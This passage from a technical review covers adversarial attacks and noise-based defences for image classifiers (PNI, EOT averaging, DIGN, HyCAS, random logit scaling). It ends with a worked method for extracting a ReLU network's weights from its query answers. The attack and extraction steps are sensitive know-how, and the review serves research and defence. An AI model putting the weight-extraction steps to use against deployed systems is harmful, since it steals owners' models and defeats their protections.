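| α, layer 3 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
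| α, layer 4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.097 |
| α, layer 5 | 0.004 | 5.856 | 0.771 |
| Largest α in the other 15 layers | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Clean accuracy | 92.11% | 71.00% | 84.89% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.00% | 18.11% | 45.94% |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 14.08% | 26.34% | 54.48% |

He and colleagues explain the surviving noise as an equilibrium. If α is too large, the network becomes less accurate on both clean and altered images, and if it is too small, the noise provides no regularisation. This describes where α ought to settle, but gradient descent raises α only if more noise lowers the loss on the current training images, regardless of whether the network needs more regularisation.

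That upward push probably comes from adversarial examples. PGD searches for a peak in the loss, and if the peak is narrow, almost any random change to the input lowers the loss. Random changes to the weights of an early layer have much the same effect as random changes to the image's pixels, so they should tend to lower the loss on an adversarial example and raise it on a clean one. That would also fit the concentration of noise in the first five layers.

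It would also help explain the middle column. If PGD runs on the noiseless network, its examples are designed to raise that network's loss, not the noisy network's. Adding more noise makes those examples less harmful, and the attack never adjusts in response. One coefficient reached 5.856, and He and colleagues suspect that the gradients exploded. They describe the training of α as a game between attacker and defender, which requires the attack to be computed with the same noise as the update.

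At α = 5.856, the noise is nearly six times the size of the weights, so the weights account for less than 3% of the variance in that layer. The network may have reached 71% accuracy on clean images only because a ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to its output, so information can bypass a layer dominated by noise.

Even in the successful run, 12 of the 20 coefficients ended below 0.01. Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Learn2Perturb*, saw this as PNI's main weakness, because adversarial training slows the coefficients' drift towards zero without stopping it. Their alternative adds noise to activations and trains the weights and the noise strengths in alternating steps. Its loss has an extra term that falls as the noise grows, and a minimum value keeps the strengths from vanishing. On ResNet-20 this gave 51.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.9% for PNI, with clean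 accuracy about one point lower. *Rethinking Feature Uncertainty in Stochastic Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also rewards larger variances, through their logarithm. Such rewards work, but the designer must choose a weight for each one, and so again partly decides how much noise the network gets.

### Results on CIFAR-10

PNI raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-20 from 83.84% with plain adversarial training to 84.89%. It also raised accuracy from 39.14% to 45.94% under PGD and from 46.55% to 54.48% under FGSM. The PNI figures are averages over five trials, with a spread of at most half a point. This was a good result in 2019, when most defences either lost clean accuracy or had already failed against stronger attacks. PNI had little room to improve on MNIST, where accuracy under PGD was 94.75% for adversarial training and 94.99% for PNI on the weights, according to the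 supplement by He and colleagues.

The location of the noise mattered less than its presence. Under PGD attack, accuracy was 45.94% with noise on the weights, 43.25% with noise on the input image, 43.63% with noise on every layer's inputs, and 43.83% with noise on every layer's outputs. Combining weight noise with activation noise brought no benefit, with accuracies of 43.57% and 43.80%. He et al. say they don't fully understand why weight noise works best, but their intuition is that it acts on each connection separately, while activation noise acts on all of a neuron's outgoing connections together.

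Using more than one α per layer helped somewhat. On their code page, He and colleagues report 48.40% accuracy under PGD, and slightly better clean accuracy, with a separate coefficient for each channel (the part of a layer that belongs to one filter). One coefficient per weight gave 49.07% under PGD but lowered clean accuracy by four points. The published experiments use one coefficient per layer.

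### Other attacks and rival defences

The C&W attack doesn't limit how much it can change an input, so He and colleagues measured the average size of the change it needed to fool the network, in Euclidean distance. For an undefended network, the average was 0.12. For a ResNet-20 with four times as many channels, plain adversarial training raised this to 1.97, and PNI did no better at 1.95. For the larger ResNet-18, PNI raised it from 2.39 to 2.62. Their attack took very few gradient steps, 10 in each search.

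Jeddi and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 steps and varied the attack's confidence, κ, which sets how far past the decision boundary the altered image must go. PNI's accuracy was 66.9% at κ = 0, 34.0% at κ = 1 and 0.8% at κ = 5. Plain adversarial training scored 0% throughout, as any deterministic network should against a successful attack of unlimited size. We can therefore infer little from PNI's 66.9% about where its boundaries lie. New noise can move an image back across a boundary it has only just crossed, but this becomes less likely as κ grows, so accuracy falls.

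In a black-box transfer test, He and colleagues crafted PGD examples on one ResNet-18 and tried them on another. Examples from a plain adversarially trained network left a PNI network with 75.13% accuracy, and examples from the PNI network left the plain one with 75.23%. They concluded that noise in a network doesn't weaken the attacks crafted on it. The result is some evidence for this, but the transferred examples did limited damage in both directions, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

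The supplement to the paper by He and colleagues adds a test in which the attacker trains a substitute, an older network called AlexNet, on the same task. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points for plain adversarial training and 1.9 points for PNI, although the PNI network was less accurate both on clean inputs and under attack.

The ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) attack uses only the network's output scores. It estimates each slope by changing the input slightly and comparing scores. On 200 images, it succeeded almost 80% of the time against plain adversarial training, 57.72% against noise on the weights, 69.61% against noise on the activations, and 50.00% against both together. These are PNI's largest gains, and also the hardest to interpret. If the network draws fresh noise for each query, the noise changes the difference between two scores, and dividing by a tiny change in the input magnifies that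 error, so ZOO may have failed because its slope estimates were poor.

PNI was also more accurate under PGD than the earlier noise defences. He and colleagues list 49.1% for PNI on the widened ResNet-20, 40% for Random Self-Ensemble and 25% for PixelDP, all with clean accuracy between 87% and 88%, but each defence used a different architecture. Plain adversarial training on the widened ResNet-20 already reached 46.1%, so at most three points of PNI's nine-point lead over Random Self-Ensemble are due to trainable noise. Unlike PNI, PixelDP offers a robustness guarantee.

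A closer competitor is Adv-BNN, which combines adversarial training with a learned distribution for every weight. He et al. list its accuracy as 45.4% under PGD and 79.7% on clean images, but object that it doubles the model's size and needs more than ten passes per prediction.

### Larger networks, and the noise switched off

He and colleagues repeated the comparison on deeper and wider networks, and tested each trained PNI network a second time without its noise. The multipliers in the table give the number of channels relative to the standard ResNet-20.

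| Network | Clean accuracy, plain adversarial training | Clean accuracy, PNI | PGD, plain adversarial training | PGD, PNI with noise on | PGD, PNI with noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 83.8% | 84.9% | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 85.6% | 85.9% | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 85.9% | 84.7% | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 86.5% | 86.8% | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
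| ResNet-20, 1.5× | 85.8% | 86.0% | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-20, 2× | 86.3% | 86.2% | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% |
| ResNet-20, 4× | 87.5% | 87.7% | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

With the noise on, PNI beat plain adversarial training under PGD in all seven networks. The gain shrank from 6.8 points to 3.0 as ResNet-20 became wider. It showed no clear pattern with depth: it was 1.4 points for ResNet-32 and 7.7 for ResNet-44. Clean accuracy usually rose a little but fell by more than a point in ResNet-44, so the claim that PNI improves both clean and adversarial accuracy holds for most of these networks but not all.

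The last column is the most relevant to the later attacks. In the more detailed run on the standard ResNet-20, accuracy under PGD fell from 45.94% to 31.45% when the noise was off, well below the 39.14% of plain adversarial training. Every variant scored between 31% and 35% without the noise, wherever He and colleagues had put it. Among the seven networks, only ResNet-56 stayed ahead of plain adversarial training with the noise off.

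If the noise had mainly smoothed the network during training, the trained weights should have been more robust even with the noise removed. Instead, they were usually less robust than weights from adversarial training alone. Removing the noise did not generally impair the network, since clean accuracy on ResNet-20 rose slightly, from 84.89% to 85.48%. This is evidence against the explanation that the weights were less robust because the network was trained with noise and tested without it.

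The supplement by He and colleagues presents the tighter clustering of the first layer's weights under PNI as evidence of regularisation. This evidence is weak because, in a standard ResNet, batch normalisation follows each convolution and rescales its output, so smaller weights need not make the function flatter.

### The case against gradient obfuscation

If robustness disappears when the noise is removed, the noise may only have been spoiling the gradients that PGD depends on, without making adversarial examples any rarer. He and colleagues recognised this possibility, called gradient obfuscation, and gave two arguments against it.

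Their first argument uses a checklist by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), who had broken a series of defences and noted five common signs of obfuscated gradients.

| Symptom of obfuscation | What He and colleagues answered for PNI |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat iterative ones | PGD does more damage than FGSM in every network tested |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box ones | Transferred examples do less damage than direct attacks |
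| Attacks of unlimited size fail to reach 100% success | Accuracy falls to 0% as the size limit grows |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | Gradient attacks do find examples once the limit is larger |
| A larger size limit doesn't increase success | Success increases with the limit |

The fourth answer is an argument, not a test. The symptom is that random search succeeds on images where a gradient attack fails at the same size limit, and the gradient attack's success at a larger limit doesn't rule that out. More generally, the checklist can only raise suspicion. With a noisy gradient, PGD may still do more damage than FGSM, and more at larger size limits, but far less than it would with a cleaner gradient.

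The second argument is that PNI still helps when the attack takes more steps. Each PGD step uses one draw of the noise, so a single step may move in the wrong direction, but over many steps the errors should partly cancel. He and colleagues raised the number of steps from 7 to 100 on ResNet-18. Accuracy levelled off at around 40 steps with both PNI and plain adversarial training, and PNI stayed ahead. They reasoned that 100 steps should have broken PNI if its main protection came from misleading single-draw gradients.

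This is partly right, since repeated steps do roughly average out the noise. But PGD uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every pixel by a fixed amount. In the set-up Jeddi and colleagues took from PNI, that amount is 0.01, about a third of the maximum total change of 8/255. Whenever the noise flips a sign, the pixel moves back by that much. The attack can stop improving because it is moving back and forth around a good solution, and more steps of the same size won't fix that.

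He and colleagues weakened their initial claim, concluding that even if PNI involves some gradient obfuscation, this is not the main cause of the improvement. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) later used PNI as their counterexample in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, as a defence that passes all five checks but gets most of its apparent robustness from obfuscated gradients.

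## Does robustness gained from injected noise survive an attacker who averages the noise out?

PNI's robustness mostly doesn't survive averaging. When the attacker averages the gradient over many noise draws, PNI networks are less robust than the same networks trained without noise. Some of PNI's successors reportedly do much better. The defence in *DIGN* (Ye, Wang and Zhou, 2026) keeps most of its gain at every level of averaging tested, although stronger attacks seem to exist, judging by the paper's own figures. These results concern noise that is redrawn each time the network runs, since averaging has no effect on fixed noise.

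### What averaging costs the attacker

An attacker can't choose the noise that a network will draw when it classifies her finished image. She therefore wants a change that raises the loss on average over the draws. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input for one noise draw, and μ the mean of g over all draws. Expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates μ by running the network K times on the same image and averaging the gradients:

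ĝ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

Let V be the variance of g across noise draws, meaning the average of ‖g − μ‖². Because the draws are independent, the products of different errors average to zero, leaving K squared errors that each average V. Taking the mean divides the summed error by K, so its square is divided by K². The expected squared error of ĝ is therefore V/K, and halving the error itself takes four times as many draws. Ye and colleagues point out that the relative squared error, V/(K‖μ‖²), matters more. An attacker needs more draws when the gradients mostly point in different directions than when they mostly agree.

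Suppose the gradient at one pixel has mean 1 and standard deviation 3. PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A single draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, the average of five draws 77%, and the average of 25 draws 95%.

Extra PGD steps are a poor substitute for averaging. If each step is a third of the maximum change, as it roughly was in the tests of PNI, wrong gradient signs keep moving the pixel back. A short calculation shows that, on average, the pixel is only 58% of the way to the most harmful limit, however many steps the attack takes. Averaging 25 draws per step raises this to 98%. He and colleagues' 100-step attack on PNI therefore could not settle whether PNI's gradients were misleading.

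### Why PNI could pass the checklist

The same pixel shows that the five-sign checklist for gradient obfuscation, which He and colleagues took from Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, can miss the problem. None of the signs need appear even when noise makes both FGSM and PGD much weaker than they could be. Without averaging, a single full-size FGSM step moves the pixel on average 26% of the way to the harmful limit, while PGD, which is iterative, moves it 58%. Random sampling moves it 0% on average. Raising the limit lets both gradient attacks do more damage, and without a limit they eventually succeed. The noise also hampers a black-box attacker who doesn't average.

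Athalye and his co-authors had warned that their checklist for obfuscated gradients might not cover every case, but Popovic and colleagues cite eight papers, including the one on PNI, that treated it as a sufficient test. They recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, though they note that even this may not catch every obfuscated gradient.

### PNI under an averaged attack

Popovic and colleagues tested PNI on two networks. They trained a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from scratch on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They also fine-tuned a DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size already trained on all 1,000 classes, with PNI on the weights of one fully connected layer in each block. They compared each PNI network with a counterpart that had the same adversarial training but no noise. The attacks were FGSM and ten-step PGD, with five random restarts. The EOT versions averaged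 25 gradients per step for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S, which took more compute to attack.

The table gives accuracy when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 4/255. The networks without noise have no EOT results because there is nothing to average.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM with EOT | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no noise | 78.12% | 61.72% | – | 50.94% | – |
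| PNI on weights, one α per layer | 82.02% | 71.24% | 60.64% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| PNI on weights, one α per channel | 82.54% | 72.68% | 60.36% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| PNI on weights, one α per weight | 79.76% | 72.42% | 62.86% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| PNI on activations, one α per layer | 82.08% | 67.32% | 56.90% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| PNI on activations, one α per channel | 81.92% | 67.90% | 57.84% | 55.92% | 43.34% |
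| DeiT-S, no noise | 65.04% | 39.98% | – | 27.24% | – |
| PNI on weights, one α per layer | 68.77% | 47.12% | 41.56% | 31.07% | 25.90% |
| PNI on weights, one α per channel | 67.40% | 45.07% | 40.78% | 30.22% | 26.11% |
| PNI on weights, one α per weight | 67.02% | 44.24% | 40.61% | 29.99% | 26.13% |

On ResNet-50, PNI's default setting appears to raise accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attacker averages out the noise, accuracy falls to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. One FGSM step with averaging lowers this network's accuracy as much as ten PGD steps without it.

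The results at a limit of 2/255 follow the same pattern. PNI scored between one and five points above its counterpart on ResNet-50 under ordinary PGD, and between three and six points below it under PGD with EOT. Across both limits and both networks, PNI did better than its counterpart in all 16 comparisons under ordinary PGD and worse in all 16 when the attacker averaged out the noise.

PNI still helped against the weaker attack, FGSM with EOT, in seven of the 16 comparisons: all six on DeiT-S, and ResNet-50 at 4/255 with one α per weight. The largest gain was 1.6 points. These gains are weak evidence for PNI, because the same networks did worse than their counterparts under PGD with EOT, and on DeiT-S the attacker averaged only five draws.

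The use of five restarts could make PNI look less robust than it is. An attack might count as successful if any single noisy pass misclassifies the input, in which case noise alone would lower PNI's measured accuracy somewhat. That could matter for DeiT-S, where the deficits under PGD with EOT are only one or two points. It can't explain the 16-point drop on ResNet-50, because both versions of the attack used the same number of restarts.

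PNI's higher clean accuracy suggests why averaging out the noise leaves the network less robust than plain adversarial training would. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist the examples it is trained on, and PNI's noise also interferes with the attack that generates them. The examples are therefore probably weaker, so the weights learn to resist less and the network keeps more of its clean accuracy, as networks trained against weak attacks usually do. When the noise was switched off in He et al.'s own ResNet-20, it had higher clean accuracy but lower accuracy under PGD than with plain adversarial training.

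### The earlier adaptive test

Two years before, Dziedzic and Krishnan had attacked PNI with knowledge of its noise and got a milder result. They used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with networks closer to those in the original paper. They added EOT to He and colleagues' PGD attack, raised the number of steps to as many as 1,000, and ran an adaptive C&W attack with 200 steps.

Under the C&W attack, PNI was about as robust as plain adversarial training for most perturbation sizes, and slightly more robust for large ones. In most cases PNI did worse than adversarial training combined with Random Self-Ensemble, whose noise has a fixed strength. Learning the noise strength therefore seems to have helped little. When Dziedzic and Krishnan made Random Self-Ensemble's noise levels trainable, as in PNI, the noise usually shrank too far and the network became much less robust.

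They also measured how averaging affects Random Self-Ensemble without adversarial training. Ten draws lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws had progressively less effect. They concluded that the defence obfuscates its gradients, but EOT only partly undoes this.

Their black-box test shows that a failed attack can be uninformative. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and walks along the decision boundary towards the original. Fresh noise moves that boundary at every query. Only about 20% of the starting images for Random Self-Ensemble were still misclassified when the main part of the attack began. PNI did well, as did Random Self-Ensemble combined with adversarial training, but the attack didn't average over repeated queries. Averaging would have helped the attack, but it would have taken several times as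 many queries.

The two studies report different drops in PNI's robustness, perhaps because they used different networks and amounts of averaging. Neither found a substantial advantage over plain adversarial training once the attacker accounted for the noise.

### The first successors

Learn2Perturb, by Jeddi and colleagues, came a year after PNI and learns activation noise in alternating steps. Weight-covariance alignment followed in 2021 and learns noise whose strength differs by direction. Popovic and colleagues list both among the defences that relied on the checklist. Either may still survive EOT, but passing the checklist is little evidence that it does.

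### DIGN: training a network to use its noise

DIGN draws fresh noise of fixed strength and trains the network's response to it instead of the noise coefficient. Ye and colleagues start with an adversarially trained wide residual network and freeze all its weights. They then give each channel its own adapter before every ReLU. An adapter is a tiny network with one input and one output, and it acts identically at every position in the image. The activation u becomes ReLU(u + f(u)), where f is the adapter's correction. In the smaller network, 3,600 adapters increase the parameter count by about 6%.

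The adapters start with an output of zero, so inserting them doesn't change the network's output. Training then adjusts only the adapters. It adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The adversarial training examples come from a ten-step PGD attack that averages over four noise draws at each step. The loss rewards correct answers on noisy clean images and penalises any difference between the predictions for clean and attacked images.

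After training, Ye and colleagues add a bilateral filter between the noise and the network. The filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are close by and similar in colour, which smooths out noise but preserves edges. They apply it 50 times to each image. The finished system makes each prediction from one noisy pass rather than by a vote over several.

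The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that choose their own step sizes. For networks with noise, the set consisted of two gradient attacks, each running for 100 steps and averaging every gradient over 20 noise draws. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Version | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Base network, no noise | 46.99% |
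| Base network with noise added at test time | 39.04% |
| Adapters trained and used without noise | 45.45% |
| Whole network trained from scratch with noise and adapters | 45.95% |
| DIGN with the noise removed at test time | 37.38% |
| DIGN without the filter | 69.99% |
| Full DIGN | 76.11% |

The full system gains 29 points over its base with almost the same clean accuracy, about 82%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 23.20% to 46.16%, while clean accuracy falls by four points. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 15.43% to 35.47%, while clean accuracy falls by five points.

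As with PNI, removing the noise from DIGN leaves a network less robust than one that never had any. But DIGN's gain, unlike PNI's, survives an attacker who averages 20 draws. Training everything together from scratch, the version closest to PNI's approach, gives no gain over the base network.

### Is DIGN robust, or just expensive to attack?

Ye and colleagues measured how well the gradients of DIGN without its filter agree across noise draws. For each of 100 images, they computed the gradient under 32 draws and compared the results in pairs by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The average was 0.43 for the base network with noise and 0.51 for the network trained from scratch, but only 0.00095 for DIGN, whose gradients are nearly as unrelated as random directions.

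This could protect the network in two ways. If μ is small, no single change to the image raises the loss much across the noise draws, and the network really is more robust, at least to small changes. If μ is substantial but V is far larger, a harmful direction exists, but the attacker needs many draws to find it. We can't distinguish these cases from the cosines, because they show only that μ is small relative to the individual gradients, not its absolute size.

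The average cosine between gradients, c, gives a rough estimate of how many draws an attacker needs. If the gradients have similar lengths, V/‖μ‖² is about (1 − c)/c, which is 1.3 for the base network with noise and about 1,050 for DIGN. Against DIGN, an attacker would therefore need roughly 1,000 draws per step before the error in her estimate was as small as the gradient itself, whereas Ye and colleagues used at most 30.

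| Noise draws per step | DIGN without the filter | Full DIGN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.90% | 80.49% |
| 20 | 70.33% | about 80% |
| 30 | 68.67% | 79.67% |

These figures are for 20-step PGD. Without the filter, accuracy fell by about 2.3 points per doubling of the draws between 5 and 20 draws, and by about 2.8 points per doubling between 20 and 30. The decline had not slowed by 30 draws, so 68.67% is an upper bound on the network's robustness, and probably a loose one.

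With the filter, accuracy levels off after ten draws, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of stability. Two of their other attacks cast doubt on this because they lowered accuracy further. The first turned off the noise while crafting the attack and treated the filter as if it did nothing in the backward pass. It used 20 gradients per image, compared with 400 for PGD with 20 draws per step, yet it lowered accuracy to 75.81%, against 79.57% for PGD. The second, Square, uses only the network's scores and lowered accuracy to 75.69%.

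A cruder gradient did better than the exact one, and a black-box attack did better than white-box PGD. The second result is on the checklist of signs of gradient obfuscation. Most likely, 50 passes of filtering make the exact gradient a poor guide for the attack. If so, the flat curve shows only that PGD had stopped improving. Square's larger budget may explain part of its lead, since 5,000 queries with 20 draws each come to 100,000 passes per image.

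The obvious next attack would skip the filter's gradient and also average over many noise draws. Ye and colleagues report each part separately but not the two together. The combined attack would be practical to run. At their measured speed of 1.36 milliseconds per pass, 20 steps with 1,000 draws each would take about 27 seconds of forward passes per image, plus the backward passes. It would also use fewer passes than Square did.

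Some of the gain is probably real. The most damaging attack so far still leaves DIGN almost 29 points above its base network, and a search that doesn't use gradients did no more damage. But DIGN's designers ran all of these tests, and PNI's advantage also looked solid until someone else attacked it.

A certificate would not answer the question either, because it would cover only small changes to the image. DIGN adds the same kind of input noise as randomised smoothing, so a vote over many passes could carry a guarantee. But with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 100,000 draws, the certified radius could not exceed about 0.38, whereas changing every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74.

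### HyCAS: noise with a guarantee

Certificates still have an advantage over measured robustness because they hold against any attack, including EOT. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) aims for both certified and measured robustness in one network. Its defence, HyCAS, replaces each convolution with three parallel branches that contain random filters and random masks, and limits how strongly each branch can amplify a change in its input.

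HyCAS can certify robustness in two ways, through randomised smoothing or through a limit on how far the whole network's averaged scores can move when the input changes. If moving the input by a distance r can move those scores by at most 2r, then no change shorter than a quarter of the gap between the top two scores can alter the answer. On CIFAR-10, 44.3% of images were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 0.75, while the best earlier method in the comparison reached 39.1%.

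The second certificate needs care because each HyCAS block can double a change, so ten blocks in a row could multiply it by 1,024. Dhar and colleagues therefore scale down the final layer until the bound for the whole network is 2, but this also shrinks the gap between the scores, on which the certificate depends. Some of the results depend on this scaling. With smoothing noise of 0.25, randomised smoothing alone cannot certify a radius above about 0.95, yet Dhar and colleagues report that HyCAS certifies 8.5% of images to a radius of 2.

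The tests against actual attacks provide less evidence about averaging. HyCAS kept 70.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 57.5% for a randomised-smoothing baseline. On chest X-rays, it kept 86.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 74.2% for adversarial training. Dhar and colleagues held the noise fixed while crafting each adversarial example, and argue that this keeps the gradients well defined and makes gradient masking unlikely.

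The strength of that test depends on whether the finished example is tested on the same noise draw used to create it. If it is, the attacker knows the noise in advance, which makes the attack stronger than a real one. If the draw is new, she has optimised against a single sample, and the errors can't cancel from step to step as they do in ordinary PGD. The paper doesn't make clear which applies. It reports no attack that averages over the noise, although it notes that such attacks have often defeated earlier randomised defences. HyCAS also takes about 15 times as long per image as an ordinary network.

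### When the attacker has only queries

To average out the noise, an attacker with a copy of the network needs more computing time, but one without a copy needs to send more queries, which the owner can count, charge for or cut off. Noise could therefore be more useful against attackers who can only send queries, even if averaging defeats it in principle.

In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) multiply the network's logits, the raw scores it turns into probabilities, by a new positive random number m for each query, without adding any noise to the network. Multiplying by a positive number never changes the top class, so accuracy stays the same. But an attacker who compares the scores for two slightly different images can't tell whether a score changed because of the image or because of m.

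The method was tested against the Square attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.05 allowed per pixel. In the adaptive version, the attacker sends each image k times and averages the outputs. The table gives the attack's success rate, so lower is better for the defender.

| Defence | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input (strength 0.01) | 57% | 77% | 83% | 97% | 93% | 84% |
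| Noise on the logits | 57% | 66% | 70% | 87% | 89% | 84% |
| Noise on internal features | 59% | 67% | 72% | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 40% | 51% | 55% | 62% | 72% | 74% |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36% | 41% | 43% | 76% | 70% | 73% |

Averaging weakens every defence in the table. Random scaling holds up best, but averaging still raises the attack's success rate from well under half of the images to about three quarters. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that enough repeated queries can average out the randomness, but argue that the extra queries make an attack more expensive and easier to detect.

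The attacker can also average too much. With a limit of 10,000 queries, k = 100 leaves only 100 attack steps, which probably explains why success against the first three defences falls at that setting. Moderate averaging doesn't always help either. In a test on a different sample of images, 10,000 queries without averaging gave a success rate of 90% against the input noise and 43% against the wider random scaling. The same number of queries with k = 10 gave 83% and 43%. The jump from k = 10 to k = 25 looks too large for averaging alone to explain, and those runs used a different number of images, so comparisons across that gap are uncertain.

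Random scaling has a more basic weakness, because one random number multiplies all the logits in an answer. Suppose the true logits are 4, 2 and −1. The first is 2 above the second and 5 above the last, so the ratio of the gaps is 0.4. If the random multiplier m is 10, the gaps become 20 and 50, and the ratio is still 0.4. An attacker who tracks this ratio instead of the logits removes the randomness with a single query. The ratio also reaches zero exactly where the top two classes tie, so she can use it to find the same decision boundary.

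Dashtbani and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence and receives the scaled logits, but they test only averaging. The scaled logits are also enough to compute a ratio of the kind used in one of AutoAttack's existing losses. The team designed a tailored attack for a rival defence, which uses no randomness and instead bends the scores into a wave to trap the attacker. Their version of the Square attack reverses direction whenever it gets stuck, which raised its success rate from 46% to 81%.

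Random scaling doesn't affect attacks that use only the predicted label, because it never changes the label. These attacks usually need thousands of queries, while score-based attacks may need dozens. Noise inside the network, as in PNI, can change the label from one query to the next. This interferes with label-only attacks, but it also makes some answers to ordinary users wrong.

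## How can an attacker recover a network's weights from its answers?

If a network uses ReLU neurons and returns precise scores, an attacker can work out its weights one layer at a time. She finds inputs where a single neuron switches on or off and measures how the slope of the output changes there. Newer attacks need only the predicted label. Most of the networks researchers have fully extracted are small, and most of the attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic.

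### Why a ReLU network is piecewise linear

As long as no ReLU neuron switches on or off, every layer acts as a fixed matrix, in which the rows of the neurons that are off contain only zeros. Multiplying these matrices together gives a single linear function:

f(x) = Γx + β

Γ is a matrix of slopes and β is a constant term, and both stay the same until some neuron switches on or off. The attack in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) is built on this property.

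A neuron's critical points are the inputs at which its value before the ReLU is exactly zero, and together they form its critical hyperplane. For a first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b, the hyperplane is the set of inputs x where w·x + b = 0, which is a straight line if the network has two inputs and a flat plane if it has three. The slopes of the first layer's outputs change where a first-layer neuron switches on or off, so a second-layer neuron's hyperplane bends wherever it crosses one from the first layer. Third-layer hyperplanes bend where they cross those of either earlier layer. Together, the hyperplanes divide the input space into regions, and the network is linear within each.

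A first-layer neuron's weight vector is perpendicular to its hyperplane. An attacker who finds the hyperplane's direction and position therefore knows the neuron's signature, which is its weights and bias up to a single scale factor that may be negative.

### A worked example with two neurons

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, explain the attack on a network they write as ⟨2,2,1⟩, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Suppose the neurons, A and B, have no biases and the network computes

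f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) + 2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

The attacker, who doesn't know these numbers, starts by searching along a line, such as x₂ = 2. At x₁ = 0 the output is 4 and rises by 2 per unit of x₁. At x₁ = 2 the output is 14 and rises by 8 per unit. The slopes differ, so at least one neuron must switch in between. If only one does, the lines 4 + 2x₁ and 8x₁ − 2 must meet at the critical point. They meet at x₁ = 1, where both equal 6. She queries (1, 2), gets 6, and accepts the point as critical. Any other answer would mean that several neurons switch within this interval, and she would split it and try again.

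Next she measures the slopes on either side of the critical point.

| Position | Slope along x₁ | Slope along x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Just to the right, A on | 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 | 3 × (−1) + 2 × 1 = −1 |
| Just to the left, A off | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Difference | 6 | −3 |

B is on and contributes a slope of 2 at both positions, so it cancels in the subtraction. The difference is A's weights, 2 and −1, multiplied by the outgoing weight of 3. Dividing by the first entry removes the unknown 3 and gives the signature (1, −0.5). A's value is zero at (1, 2), so its bias on this scale is −(1 × 1 − 0.5 × 2) = 0. The same procedure at a critical point of B gives (1, 1).

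A neuron with weights −2 and 1, switched on to the left of the point instead of the right, would produce the same differences, so the attacker still has to determine the sign of the weights. The next layer's weights can compensate for a wrong positive scale, but a wrong sign switches the neuron on in the wrong half of the input space. In this small network, she can test A alone by moving in the direction (1, −1), which leaves B's value unchanged. A step of 0.01 in that direction raises the output from 6 to 6.09, while the opposite step leaves it at 6. A is therefore on in the first direction, which fits the weights 2 and −1. She can then find the outgoing weights by solving linear equations.

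In practice, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov step along one input at a time and measure the slope along that same input. This allows larger steps, which reduces rounding errors, but it gives only the sizes 6 and 3, without the minus sign. To recover the sign, they move both inputs together. The slope then changes by 3 instead of 9, so the weights must have opposite signs.

### Grouping, signs and the next layer

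In a deep network, a search line crosses hyperplanes from every layer, and the attacker can't tell at first which neuron she has found. She computes a signature at each critical point as though the point belonged to a first-layer neuron. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give matching signatures, because its hyperplane is flat. Points from deeper neurons give signatures that almost never match, so she keeps the ones that recur. The parasitic layers of Chabanne and colleagues add extra hyperplanes, which are meant to complicate this search.

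Once the attacker has the first layer, she can compute its output for any input and treat the rest as a network with one fewer layer. She can't directly control the inputs to this smaller network, so she moves the original input in many random directions and solves a system of equations for the weights. Typically about half of the neurons in the previous layer are off at any one critical point. Measurements there contain no information about the weights attached to those neurons, so each critical point gives only a partial signature.

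An attacker can join two partial signatures if the entries they share all differ by the same factor. Suppose one is (2, −1, 3, ?) and the other is (?, 2, −6, 4). Both shared entries differ by a factor of −2, so the two signatures probably belong to the same neuron, whose full signature is (2, −1, 3, −2).

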